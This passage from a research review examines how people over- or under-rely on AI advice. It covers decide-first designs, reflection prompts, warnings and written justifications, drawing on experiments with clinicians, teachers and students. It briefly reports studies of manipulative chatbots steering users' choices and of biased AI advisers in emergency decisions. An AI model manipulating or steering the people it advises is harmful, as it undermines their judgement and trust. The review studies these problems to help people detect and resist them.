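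Accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Deciding first had no overall benefit. The two groups' results diverged significantly across the blocks, but contrary to Schlicker and colleagues' prediction, the decide-first group did worse in the last block, classifying 52% of the sounds correctly compared with 65% in the other group.

In the last block, the AI was wrong about every sound and there were only two possible answers, so these percentages are also the shares of wrong recommendations that people rejected. The decide-first group accepted the other 48%. In some of those cases, people had made the same mistake before they saw the recommendation. But the group's first answers were more accurate than its final ones, so people must also have switched from correct answers to wrong ones.

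In the last block, the groups differed by little more than one sound per person. That gap is about 1.7 times its standard error, so by itself it could be due to chance. The results give good reason to doubt that deciding first protects people from a failing AI, but only weak evidence that it makes them more vulnerable.

Across the four blocks, the decide-first group's unassisted answers stayed about equally accurate, but their confidence in those answers fell. Their trust in the AI also fell, but more slowly. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people overestimated the AI because its accuracy was announced as 96%, and so doubted their own judgement when it disagreed with them. Consistent with this explanation, only six of the 48 people mentioned the AI's declining reliability unprompted, and only 18 reported it when asked directly about changes.

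The explanation accounts for why people deferred, but not for why those who had decided first deferred more. If that difference is real, deciding first may have made the disagreements more obvious, though the experiment didn't test this. Someone who sees the word "abnormal" before hearing an ambiguous sound may not notice any conflict, whereas someone who has just answered "normal" finds out each time a supposedly excellent system gives a different answer.

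The study also presented the blocks in the same order every time, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results. The last block combined a complete failure of the AI with mismatched pictures, so the design can't separate their effects. Participants heard isolated recordings without meeting a patient, and nearly half had no professional experience. Real malfunctions may be subtler or come and go, and Schlicker and colleagues expect time pressure and competing demands to make them even harder to catch.

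### Teachers and doctors with advice from language models

An experiment with trainee teachers further supports Shaw's suggestion that people form their own answer before turning to an AI. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, divided 240 students at a Chinese university into three equal groups. One group decided before seeing the AI's recommendation, one saw the recommendation first, and one had no AI.

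The students read twelve classroom scenarios. For each, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. GPT-4 drafted recommendations for the scenarios, which Yan edited and seven experts reviewed. Half of the recommendations each student saw were misleading. In one scenario, a pupil rarely speaks in class but takes notes and completes the work. The sound recommendation was to treat silence alone as weak evidence that the pupil wasn't engaged. The misleading one was to take the silence as a sign of low engagement and call on pupils at random.

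An answer counted as correct only if both the plan and the reason matched the experts' choices. With misleading recommendations, students who decided first were correct 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the AI first. With sound recommendations, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%, not a significant difference. The decide-first group did better with misleading recommendations even though only the other group was prompted to reread the scenario before giving a final answer.

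Students who decided first copied both parts of a misleading recommendation 26% of the time, compared with 47% in the other AI group. Their accuracy with misleading advice was not significantly different from that of students who had no AI. They still sometimes changed their answers after seeing the advice, going from wrong to correct on 19.5% of the items with sound advice and from correct to wrong on 10.3% of the items with misleading advice.

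The experiment still can't show that deciding first would help with a reliable system. If an AI were right 90% of the time, a loss of more than 1.8 points when its recommendations were right would outweigh a gain of 16 points when they were wrong. Yan estimated that with sound advice, deciding first changed the odds of a correct answer by between -40% and +13%, which allows for a much larger loss. The experts' choices also aren't the only defensible ones, because real teaching decisions often have several reasonable answers.

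Seeing the AI's answer first may be better when most of its advice is good. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a chatbot built on GPT-4. Graders scored the physicians' possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each, their final diagnosis and their proposed next steps. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average, and those who decided first scored 82%. The difference was not significant (the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.7 points in favour of deciding first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing the AI first). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI first did significantly better, by 8.9%.

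The physicians who decided first averaged 75% before they saw the AI's analysis, while the AI alone scored close to 90%. They therefore had much to gain from accepting its suggestions, and many did. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. These physicians were far more willing to revise their answers than the veterinary radiologists, perhaps because the chatbot summarized where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and commented on each view.

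Physicians who decided before seeing the AI's answer took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw it first. This 57-second difference was not statistically significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when Everett and colleagues excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the procedure.

Deciding first can also create a problem specific to chatbots. The decide-first physicians pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case. The system was instructed to analyse the case independently first, but judging from the transcripts, the physicians' answers seemed to influence its analysis. An AI can't provide an independent check on an answer that has already shaped its output. Designers could avoid this by having the AI generate its analysis before it receives the physician's answer.

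### When a first answer survives disagreement

The table compares the four experiments whose results can be at least partly separated by whether the AI's output was right or wrong. It shows how much people's accuracy changed when they decided first or, in the meal experiment, used any of the forcing designs.

| Task | People deciding | Share of AI outputs that were right | Change when the AI was wrong | Change when the AI was right |
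|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meals | Online workers | 75% | +19 points | −5 points (estimate) |
| Dog X-rays, clearest findings | Veterinary radiologists | 94% across all findings | +4 points | −2 points |
| Teaching scenarios | Trainee teachers | 50% | +16 points | −1 point |
| Heart sounds, last block | Doctors and medical students | 0% | −13 points | No such cases |

If the changes in the first three rows didn't depend on the AI's accuracy, the procedure would raise overall accuracy with the meals whenever the AI was right less than 79% of the time. The limit would be 67% for the X-rays and 94% for the teaching scenarios. These limits are rough, because small errors in the estimated losses would change them a lot.

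The heart sounds are an exception, since deciding first failed to help even when the AI was always wrong. What people believed about the system may explain why. Suppose a doctor expects to classify 80% of heart sounds correctly and believes that the AI is 96% accurate. If their errors are independent and they disagree about a sound, one of them must be right. The chance that it is the AI is:

(0.96 × 0.2) / (0.96 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.8) = 0.86

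On those beliefs, she should switch. If she believed the AI was only 75% accurate, the same calculation would give 0.43, and she should keep her answer. With two options and no other information, a sensible person always sides with whichever she thinks is more accurate, herself or the AI. Deciding first then doesn't change her final answers, and the time she spent forming her own is wasted.

A first answer is most useful when the person's confidence in it matches how likely it is to be right. When a listener is 99% sure of an unmistakable murmur, the chance that an AI contradicting her is right falls to about 20%, even if she believes its announced accuracy. In the heart-sound experiment, participants' confidence fell but their accuracy did not, so they had less reason to keep their correct answers.

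One of the clearest differences between the experiments is whether participants were told how accurate the AI was. Schlicker and colleagues gave participants an accuracy figure of 96% and then made it false. The reports on the meal, X-ray and teaching experiments don't mention giving participants a figure, and Everett and colleagues reminded physicians that the AI's output could contain errors. An organisation that advertises a system's accuracy while asking staff to challenge its outputs may be undermining its own safeguard. But hiding an accurate figure would make people reject more correct outputs, so it is better to give figures for the conditions in which staff use the system and update them when its performance changes.

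Expertise probably matters too. The veterinary radiologists had a median of nine years' experience and rarely switched to the AI's answer, while many of the people listening to heart sounds were still students. Experience can make a first answer more accurate, but the radiologists resisted the AI even though it was more accurate than they were. The trainee teachers had little experience and still resisted much of the misleading advice, perhaps because each scenario contained written evidence that they could reread and compare with the recommendation, which is harder to do with a faint heart murmur.

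The way people recorded their final answers may also have contributed to the different results. The radiologists could keep all 33 of their earlier judgements, but the people who classified heart sounds had to answer again every time. Answering again might prompt a fresh look, or suggest that the first answer needs changing. None of the experiments varied expertise, announced accuracy or the form of the final answer separately, so any of these could explain the difference. None set a deadline for each case, and a hurried first answer would be a poorer standard for judging the AI.

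Deciding first produces a record of how often people disagree with the AI before it has influenced them, which showing the AI's answer first cannot do. A doctor who is right about 80% of heart sounds should disagree with a 96% accurate AI on about 22% of them. When the AI is always wrong, she will disagree on about 80%. She may not notice the change while judging one sound at a time, but software could count disagreements across a whole hospital and alert someone. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to detect this kind of failure, and recommend monitoring tools.

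## Being prompted to reflect or to consider the opposite

A nurse who records her own triage score before she sees the AI's still has to decide what to do when the two differ. A prompt to help her decide can be a general instruction, such as "take your time and be thorough", or a request for structured reflection, in which she lists the findings for and against each score she is considering. It can also be a request to consider the opposite, in which she explains why the AI's score might be wrong.

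A general instruction to reflect leaves a doctor to work out what she has overlooked. Structured reflection requires her to review the patient's symptoms and test results and compare more than one answer. Considering the opposite has her focus on the faults of a single answer.

Medical researchers tested these methods on doctors reviewing their own initial diagnoses, and designers later applied them to AI.

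### Instructions to slow down

Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, gave written cases to second-year residents at three Canadian medical schools. They told some residents to be "careful, thorough, and reflective" and others to answer as quickly as possible. The first group took 30% longer over each case but was no more accurate. At that pace, a resident would see about 23% fewer patients in a shift of the same length.

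Written cases may understate how much being careful helps, because they give careful and hurried readers the same facts. At a bedside, a careful doctor can ask another question or listen to the heart again. A simulator is closer to the bedside than a written case is. *Cardiac examination and the effect of dual-processing instruction in a cardiopulmonary simulator* describes three simulator experiments on novice, intermediate and experienced trainees. Telling trainees to use both fast and slow thinking did not change how probable they considered the correct diagnosis, but it may have helped the novices resist a bias away from it.

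Slower decisions are not generally more accurate, either. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, 117 residents took 115 seconds on average to reach a correct diagnosis and 129 seconds to reach a wrong one. People take longer over hard cases and get more of them wrong, so this difference doesn't mean that speed improved accuracy. It does make time a poor measure of care, and software that treated every quick acceptance of an AI output as careless would often flag people who were right.

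Training doctors to distrust their first idea hasn't clearly worked better. In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues taught cognitive forcing strategies to 145 of 191 medical students on a four-week emergency medicine rotation and used the other 46 as a control group. In this trial, the term means habits that students must remember to apply, not a step built into the task.

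The students took a computer-based test at the end of the rotation. Two of its cases had more than one correct diagnosis, to catch students who stopped looking after finding the first. Two had an uncommon diagnosis that students could miss in favor of a more familiar one. Another two tested whether students searched for problems that weren't there. The training did not reduce the students' biases.

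A prompt at the right moment means people don't have to remember to reflect, but they may still choose not to. In *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors*, Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015) let participants decide whether to reconsider a diagnosis. In earlier work, reflection controlled by the experimenters had sometimes helped people find and correct errors. When participants controlled it, a second look was "not enough", in the words of the subtitle. One possible reason is that people reconsider when they feel doubt. Bago and De Neys had found that people with a strong wrong intuition feel little doubt.

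In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) tested a tool on volunteer clinicians from Britain, Ireland and North America, using cases designed to induce bias. They also interviewed 20 doctors at a British hospital, asking them to think aloud. The tool had no measurable overall effect on bias, although the interviews suggested that it improved the subjective quality of the doctors' thinking. A scoping review by Monash Health (2020) describes what appears to be the same trial.

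### Structured reflection

The best-known form of structured reflection in medicine is deliberate reflection, which *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes. The doctor reads the case and gives a first diagnosis. She lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those she would expect if it were right but that are absent. Then she thinks of alternative diagnoses and makes the same lists for each.

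For the 60-year-old man with a triage score of 4, the nurse would apply the method roughly as follows. His normal pulse supports the score, but his grey colour and stillness count against it. If his illness were minor, she might expect him to be moving about and complaining, and he isn't. If the correct score were 2, she would expect a fast pulse. He doesn't have one, but the beta blocker on his medicines list explains why, so his normal pulse is weaker evidence against a score of 2 than it seemed. A nurse who had merely been told to be careful might not have thought to ask which signs she should expect to see.

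In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), Sílvia Mamede and colleagues tested whether reflection could repair mistakes caused by availability bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely a diagnosis is because it comes to mind easily. The participants were 36 residents at a hospital in Rotterdam, half in their first year and half in their second.

The residents first evaluated the diagnoses of six cases, then quickly diagnosed eight new ones. Four of the new cases resembled cases from the first round but had different correct diagnoses, so a resident who relied on the resemblance would misdiagnose them. Finally, the residents diagnosed those four again using structured reflection. The table shows their average scores out of four.

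| Residents | Other cases, quickly | Cases like a recent one, quickly | Cases like a recent one, after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year | 1.42 | 2.03 | 2.31 |
| Second-year | 2.19 | 1.55 | 2.03 |

As the theory predicts, the second-year residents did worse on the cases that resembled a recent one. They gave the earlier diagnosis twice as often on these cases as on cases without the resemblance (1.44 times per resident compared with 0.72). Reflection increased correct diagnoses by about half a case per resident, which was three quarters of the accuracy they seemed to have lost because of the resemblance.

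The first-year residents showed no sign of availability bias, since they did better on the cases that resembled a recent one, but their scores also rose after reflection. If reflection worked only by undoing that bias, it should have done little for them. Reflection may also help people notice facts they missed for other reasons.

A second look could account for some of the gain, because every resident had already worked on the four cases once and no group diagnosed them again without the reflection procedure. The residents also reflected only on the cases meant to mislead them, so the trial doesn't show how often reflection would lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis in ordinary work. Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010) quotes an editorial by two doctors at Tufts Medical Center, Steven Pauker and John Wong, who objected that the researchers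 had not considered the extra time. They wrote that reflection has to be selective to be practical, and that the trial did not show how a doctor can tell when a useful rule of thumb has become a harmful bias.

Later results have varied. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* cites two reviews that rank the procedure among the most effective ways to improve diagnostic accuracy. One of them covered 28 studies of attempts to improve doctors' fast or slow thinking. Guided reflection succeeded most consistently, across five studies, but the studies measured success in different ways and mostly involved students and junior doctors. The researchers behind that review later compared a short and a long version of the procedure in a trial with 186 medical students and found no effect on diagnostic accuracy (*Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical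 Students*).

In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, reflection made students more accurate at diagnosing skin lesions. But it barely changed their confidence, which matched their accuracy no better than before. That would limit reflection's value to someone working with an AI. It may improve a doctor's diagnosis without helping her judge when to trust it over the AI's.

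### Bias or missing knowledge

The uneven results relate to a dispute about why doctors make mistakes. If a doctor knows enough to reach the right diagnosis but a mental shortcut misleads her, reflection gives her a chance to correct the error. But listing findings won't tell her which of two diseases the patient has if she doesn't know which findings distinguish them.

Experiments that create errors by planting a misleading idea support the view that shortcuts cause errors. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read the Wikipedia entry on one of two diseases. Six hours later, in what seemed to be an unrelated study, they diagnosed a series of cases. They scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases that resembled the disease they had read about and 0.70 on those that resembled the other disease. Reading the entry made one wrong answer easier to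 think of without removing any of the residents' knowledge.

However, the effect isn't dependable. The researchers who timed 117 residents tried to induce availability bias with the Rotterdam trial's method but found no significant effect.

Norman (2016), in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, accepts that researchers can induce availability bias in an experiment but argues that nobody has established how much such biases contribute to real diagnostic errors. According to the paper, teaching doctors to recognise biases does not reduce their errors, while helping them reorganise their knowledge has small but consistent benefits. Norman (2024), in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, goes further, arguing that both fast and slow thinking produce errors, and that these errors arise because the doctor lacks access to the right knowledge, not because she processes it badly. On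 this view, the two modes of thinking merely reflect the kind of knowledge she retrieves.

Mamede has also turned her attention to doctors' knowledge. In *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (2020), she and her colleagues tried to protect doctors from the bias in advance. They randomly assigned 91 residents in Brazil to practise on written cases of diseases that cause either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. In each set, the residents compared the possible diagnoses. Later, they saw a case of one disease and then a similar-looking case of another. According to a summary by an American patient-safety agency, residents without the relevant practice were twice as likely to repeat the earlier diagnosis, and their accuracy was 40% lower.

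This result makes the two explanations look less opposed. A recent case brings the wrong diagnosis to mind, but whether the doctor accepts it depends on how well she knows the findings that would rule it out. The residents in Brazil compared rival diagnoses, much as doctors do in deliberate reflection, but they did so beforehand on practice cases. If knowledge matters in this way, reflection at the bedside should help doctors who have the relevant knowledge but haven't used it. The trials only partly support this. It could explain why residents in Rotterdam benefited and the 186 medical students did not, but the students who diagnosed skin lesions also benefited.

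Reviews since then have not settled how much reflection helps in practice. Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, point out that earlier estimates combined tools for use at work with tools for teaching, which obscured how well the workplace tools perform. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* finds no strong evidence that alerting doctors to error-prone situations and offering them tools against bias reduces mistakes. It describes reducing the mental burden on doctors, through technology or other outside help, as more promising.

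Sánchez draws a similar lesson for AI. If many errors come from gaps in knowledge or difficulty choosing between competing diagnoses, an AI should help most when it supplies relevant knowledge and makes that choice easier without adding to the doctor's mental load. The studies Sánchez identified had not tested this directly.

### Questions, partial answers and warnings

Unlike the doctors in the reflection trials, a person reviewing an AI output can have the system point them to the evidence that matters, and it can do this without stating a conclusion. Suppose someone argues that bicycle lanes hurt shops because one town built some and its shops lost trade. An AI could explain that the argument fails because something else might have reduced sales, or it could instead ask, "What else might have reduced sales in that town?"

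In a 2023 experiment by Valdemar Danry and colleagues, people judged better when the AI phrased its assessment as a question than when it gave a causal explanation or no feedback, according to a summary by Poonsiriwong and colleagues. The question leaves readers to draw the conclusion, but the AI has already chosen where to direct their attention. If it chooses the wrong weakness, they may spend their effort on something irrelevant.

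The experiments on partial explanations in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* also left part of the work to the user. The idea was that people who saw only part of an explanation would have to think to complete it. The shortest-path puzzles had 264 participants and the text corrections had 210.

Full explanations reduced overreliance more than partial ones did. If the gaps in partial explanations had been what made people think, filling those gaps should have made people more careless. The result fits better with Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they let people verify the answer. People with a high need for cognition benefited more from the explanations.

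Other researchers have tried general warnings about the AI. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which people classified invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI. One warning gave the AI's track record as the percentage of its recommendations that were incorrect. Warnings made people less likely to pick up the AI's bias. In the cost-benefit rule, such a warning raises p, the person's estimate of the chance of an error. That should help when people overestimate the system, but it doesn't show which outputs are wrong, so people may become warier of the right ones too.

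The timing of a prompt may matter as much as its content. In their experiment with manipulative chatbots, Poonsiriwong and colleagues prompted some participants when monitoring software detected a manipulative tactic, and briefed others on the tactics beforehand. Only the prompts that arrived during the conversation and required no written reply significantly reduced how often people followed steered recommendations. Each condition had 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a real effect of the briefings.

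The prompts may have worked by making participants more cautious about the assistant when a warning appeared. They don't seem to have made participants better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag anything suspicious, but 80% of them flagged none of the manipulative messages, and those who received the effective prompts didn't report greater awareness of being manipulated. The added caution was useful in this experiment because the software was usually right about when to warn them. If it often interrupted good advice, the same caution would produce underreliance.

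Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite five studies, with 7,286 participants in total, in which training people to recognise emotional manipulation made them better at identifying it. The training helped them tell true claims from false ones only when it came with a prompt to think about accuracy. Norman makes a similar point about doctors, who can learn the names of biases without making fewer mistakes.

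### Questions about an AI's plan

AI systems increasingly produce long documents, and many first present an execution plan, which describes the steps they propose to take. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan would make people more critical of the result. Questioning the plan is appealing because it is shorter than a draft, and a mistake in the approach can spoil everything that follows.

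They gave 214 people writing tasks based on material such as a long set of product reviews. A participant clicked a button for AI assistance, and the system generated a plan and a draft. Some participants went on to review the draft without further questions. The others first had to answer short questions about the plan, in one of three versions:

- The "assumptions" version asked them to identify what the plan took for granted.
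- The "what if" version asked how the result would change if the AI altered a key step.
- The combined version asked about assumptions first and then about altered steps.

Afterwards, participants judged whether the draft was ready and wrote follow-up instructions. Ghosh and colleagues chose the questions to exercise different skills from psychologist Diane Halpern's framework of critical thinking. Looking for assumptions exercises argument analysis, and imagining an altered step exercises hypothesis testing.

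The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental load, but participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. Asking both sets of questions had no clear benefit over asking one and may have done harm. Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had tried both kinds of question and the version without questions.

One possible explanation is that finding an assumption makes people compare the plan with the task they were given. For example, a plan for summarising product reviews that begins by counting complaints assumes that the most frequent complaint is the most important. A reader who notices this may remember that the brief was about safety, so one report of a battery fire matters more than fifty complaints about the colour. A reader who is instead asked what would happen if the AI grouped the reviews by date could answer intelligently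 without considering whether the plan suits the brief.

The result complicates Trattner's theory that good questions are ones whose answers people can't copy from the AI. The answer to a "what if" question is hard to copy because the plan doesn't contain it, so people have to think. But what they think about may have no bearing on whether the output is right. In Trattner's example, a trial in athletes, asking which change would alter the verdict leads people directly to the flaw, but asking about an arbitrary step in a plan may not.

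Lower overreliance doesn't show that people made better decisions. Every plan has hidden assumptions, so people who look for them will find some and may send back drafts that were good enough. Whether the questions improved the final documents depends on how often that happened and whether the follow-up instructions fixed real faults.

### Biased advice in mental-health emergencies

Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Shrika Vejandla and colleagues in which 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with advice from a biased AI. Three interventions meant to force people to think failed to reduce the influence of the AI's bias, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues reported a similar pattern for choosing healthier meals, although forcing did reduce overreliance in their experiment.

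An earlier experiment on a similar decision suggests why such a bias might survive reflection. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each call concerned a man in a mental-health emergency, and participants chose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent, and randomly varied whether each summary described him as white or Black and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

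Some participants received a biased AI's recommendation about what to do. Others received a flag that described the case without recommending an action. The recommendations biased participants' decisions, but the flags did not.

Nobody in this experiment could have discovered the bias by thinking harder about one call. The same summary could describe a white man to one participant and a Black man to another, and the bias lay in how the AI's advice differed between the two versions. Each participant saw only one version, so someone could list several good reasons for and against sending the police and still not know that the AI would have advised differently if the man's race had been different. If the bias in the experiment by Vejandla and colleagues also lay in how the AI treated one group compared with another, a prompt about the case at hand would have had the same limitation. A better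 prompt might ask, "Would you make the same decision if the caller had described a white man?" Even then, the people who run the system would need to compare its advice across many cases.

### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

The contrast between flags and recommendations is relevant to a more radical proposal. Tim Miller, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), argues that cognitive forcing doesn't go far enough. It delays the AI's recommendation, which gets people to consider options and trade-offs. But the system still recommends one answer and explains only that answer, so someone who doubts it gets little help in assessing the alternatives.

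Miller proposes hypothesis-driven decision support, also called evaluative AI. As Warren and colleagues describe it, the system provides evidence for and against each possible outcome and does not recommend one. A triage system of this kind would show the nurse the evidence for and against a score of 2 and a score of 4. It would do much of the listing that deliberate reflection requires and leave the weighing to her. This could help with both sides of the dispute about medical errors, because it would show her both rival answers and findings she might not have known were relevant.

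This approach gives people no recommended answer to accept or reject, so researchers can't measure its success by overreliance or underreliance in their usual sense. They have to compare the quality of final decisions instead. People can still be misled, for instance by an invented finding or by a system that lists five points in favor of one score and only one in favor of another, which effectively recommends the first score.

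The hotline experiment tests part of this idea by comparing advice that recommended an action with information that did not. But a single flag isn't a balanced account of the evidence, and people who ignored the flags would also have avoided the AI's bias. The experiment therefore shows that leaving out a recommendation can protect people from a bad system, but it doesn't show that doing so helps them benefit from a good one. *Beyond Recommender* is a little more encouraging, since analysis without a direct recommendation reduced both kinds of error, though only when the AI performed poorly.

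Leaving out an accurate AI's recommendation withholds useful information. In the experiment by Everett and colleagues, physicians averaged 75% before they saw the analysis of an AI that scored close to 90%. If a balanced display of evidence had raised such physicians to 80%, they would have reasoned more independently than colleagues who saw a recommendation, but their patients would have been worse off than if they had copied the AI. Miller's approach makes most sense where the system is less reliable than the people using it, or where they have information about the case that the system lacks.

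It also requires effort that people may not want to make. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites earlier work in which people with a high need for cognition benefited more than others from explanations given without a recommendation. Even a nurse who likes thinking has little time to weigh three scores for every patient when the waiting room is full.

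### What a useful prompt asks for

People asked to consider the opposite will find objections to right outputs as well as wrong ones, so the value of the prompt depends on how much more often they find objections when the output is wrong. Suppose an AI's scores are right 90% of the time, and a nurse asked "Why might this score be wrong?" can think of an objection to 90% of the wrong scores and 60% of the right ones. In a thousand cases, she will object to 90 wrong scores and 540 right ones, so only one in seven of her objections will concern a wrong score. If she rejects every score she can object to, she will do much more harm than good.

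Now suppose that a narrower question, about a particular kind of evidence, leads her to object to 60% of the wrong scores and 5% of the right ones, which is 60 wrong scores and 45 right ones. She misses more errors than with the broader question, but a score she objects to is more likely to be wrong than right. These figures are invented, but they show why a prompt that raises fewer doubts can be better.

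The prompts that helped mostly directed people to specific evidence or made them compare specific alternatives. These included deliberate reflection for the Rotterdam residents, the questions about assumptions in an AI's plan, and the questions in Danry's experiment. Instructions to be careful gave Norman and colleagues' residents more time with the same facts, and self-chosen second looks gave people no new way to use the facts they had. Guided reflection was also specific, but it did not help the 186 medical students, perhaps because they did not know what the findings meant.

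More prompting is not better either. Two sets of questions about a plan did no better than one, and requiring people to write a response to a warning had no detectable benefit over asking them to reflect. People's impressions are little help in choosing between prompts. Participants preferred the "what if" questions, which worked less well, and doctors who thought aloud with a forcing tool seemed to reason better, although the tool had no measurable effect on bias.

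A useful prompt for the man with the triage score of 4 might be, "Is he taking anything that could hide a fast pulse?" The nurse would have to check his medicines, where she would find the beta blocker, a specific reason to doubt his score. The question would not help a patient whose danger shows in some other way. Whoever writes the prompts therefore needs to know how the system tends to fail, and a hospital that has just bought the system may not know that yet.

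## Writing down a reason for accepting or rejecting

A nurse can answer a prompt in her head, but if the hospital requires a written justification, she has to put her answer into words that stay on file for others to read. She can still write it after she has clicked "accept", and a reason she makes up afterwards may look no different from one she thought of beforehand.

Some university instructors in Australia already ask students to keep a "decision log", with 50 to 75 words on why they adopted or rejected each AI output, according to a news report cited in *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026). Tao and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of the idea in writing education, and it combined the justifications with a larger teaching programme, so their separate effect was unknown. They set out to test the requirement by itself. Their experiment is also unusual in studying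 writing. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly tested measures against overreliance in tasks where people choose between correct and incorrect options.

### Eight suggestions, four of them flawed

The experiment took place in a data science class at an American university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for using educational data to test their position in a debate about teaching. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, then produced eight suggestions for improving each proposal. Four were meant to be sound, and each of the others had a different planted flaw:

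- Fabrication: an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references.
- Decontextualisation: a data source that was irrelevant to the proposal.
- Invalid inference: a logically incorrect interpretation of possible results.
- Genre mismatch: a structure unsuited to a proposal, with the main hypothesis after a long background section.

Tao checked 152 of the suggestions by hand, and 147 matched the design, including all the flawed ones.

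Every student saw all eight suggestions at once, with a note that AI-generated content can include mistakes. One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion. Another group of 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| Measure | Chose only | Chose and gave reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
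| Median time, students who accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Median time, other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

Students who gave reasons accepted fewer suggestions overall, about 64% compared with 73%. The whole reduction came from flawed suggestions, so the students had not merely become more suspicious. The drop was statistically significant for each of the four flaws, while the small rise for sound suggestions was not significant. The gap between r and w, the shares of right and wrong outputs accepted, widened from 16 points to 45. Students who gave reasons were therefore better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference, which is what the definition of appropriate reliance quoted by Raees and Papangelis requires.

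The requirement is less certain to help with a better AI. Half of the suggestions were flawed, which Tao and colleagues say is well above the rate for current models. If 90% were sound and each decision had only one right answer, a fall of more than 2.7 points in the acceptance of sound suggestions would outweigh a 24-point fall in the acceptance of flawed ones. The best estimate is that acceptance of sound suggestions didn't fall, but the confidence interval includes a fall of roughly five points. Students might also look less hard for flaws if only one suggestion in ten had one.

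### Clicks, time and suspicion

A third group of 62 students used a "batch" version, modelled on commercial AI tools, which first let them apply all, none or some of the suggestions. Because of a configuration error, students who chose "some" could then select at most one suggestion. The first choice was still valid, and 20 of the 62 students (32%) chose to accept everything, almost the same share as among students who judged each suggestion separately.

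Tao and colleagues had expected separate decisions to make students more selective, but they conclude that having to give a reason made the difference, rather than the extra clicks. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), however, lists an extra click among the measures that can slow people down and reduce their reliance on AI. Because of the configuration error, the batch group can only show how many students accepted everything. Separate decisions might still have helped students who didn't accept everything to reject more of the flawed suggestions.

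Giving reasons could also have helped by giving students more time to look at each suggestion. Among students who did not accept everything, those who wrote reasons spent about 22 seconds longer per suggestion, though some of that was typing. The request for a reason may also have hinted that some suggestions were bad. Tao and colleagues reply that suspicion alone would have made students reject more sound suggestions too, and this did not happen. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of extra time and effort. To do so, they propose having another group write something equally demanding that doesn't evaluate the suggestions.

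In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, written replies to warnings had no detectable benefit. Participants only had to respond to the warning, whereas the students had to defend a particular decision, which may help explain the different results. The students also had to give a reason whether they accepted or rejected, so they couldn't avoid writing by choosing one over the other.

### What the students wrote

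The students' decisions improved more than you would expect from their reasons. When they accepted a flawed suggestion, they often wrote only vague approval, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Other students applied a general rule, such as that more evidence makes an argument stronger, without asking whether this evidence was real or relevant.

Students who rejected flawed suggestions did not always identify the flaw. Most who rejected the invalid inference identified the logical error, but fewer saw what was wrong with the fabricated theory. Fourteen students questioned whether the theory was true, including one who could not verify it and thought the journal's name sounded made up. Twenty-four objected that it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them raised no other objection. Some of these students seemed to believe that a proposal should not mention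 counterarguments, which could lead them to reject good suggestions in future.

Some students wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion. Tao and colleagues point out that a student can judge carefully and still write a short reason, but a short reason can also mean that the student wanted to finish. Students who accepted all eight suggestions typically wrote short, superficial reasons and sometimes repeated the same one.

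The better decisions don't necessarily reflect better reasoning, since a student who rejected the fabricated theory for a bad reason counts the same as one who discovered the fabrication. Tao and colleagues also didn't assess whether the revised proposals were better. Because the activity was ungraded, students had little incentive to write careful reasons. The requirement may also mostly help students who already know the subject, but the researchers couldn't test this because the activity was anonymous and they had no measure of what each student knew beforehand.

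### Whether people know their own reasons

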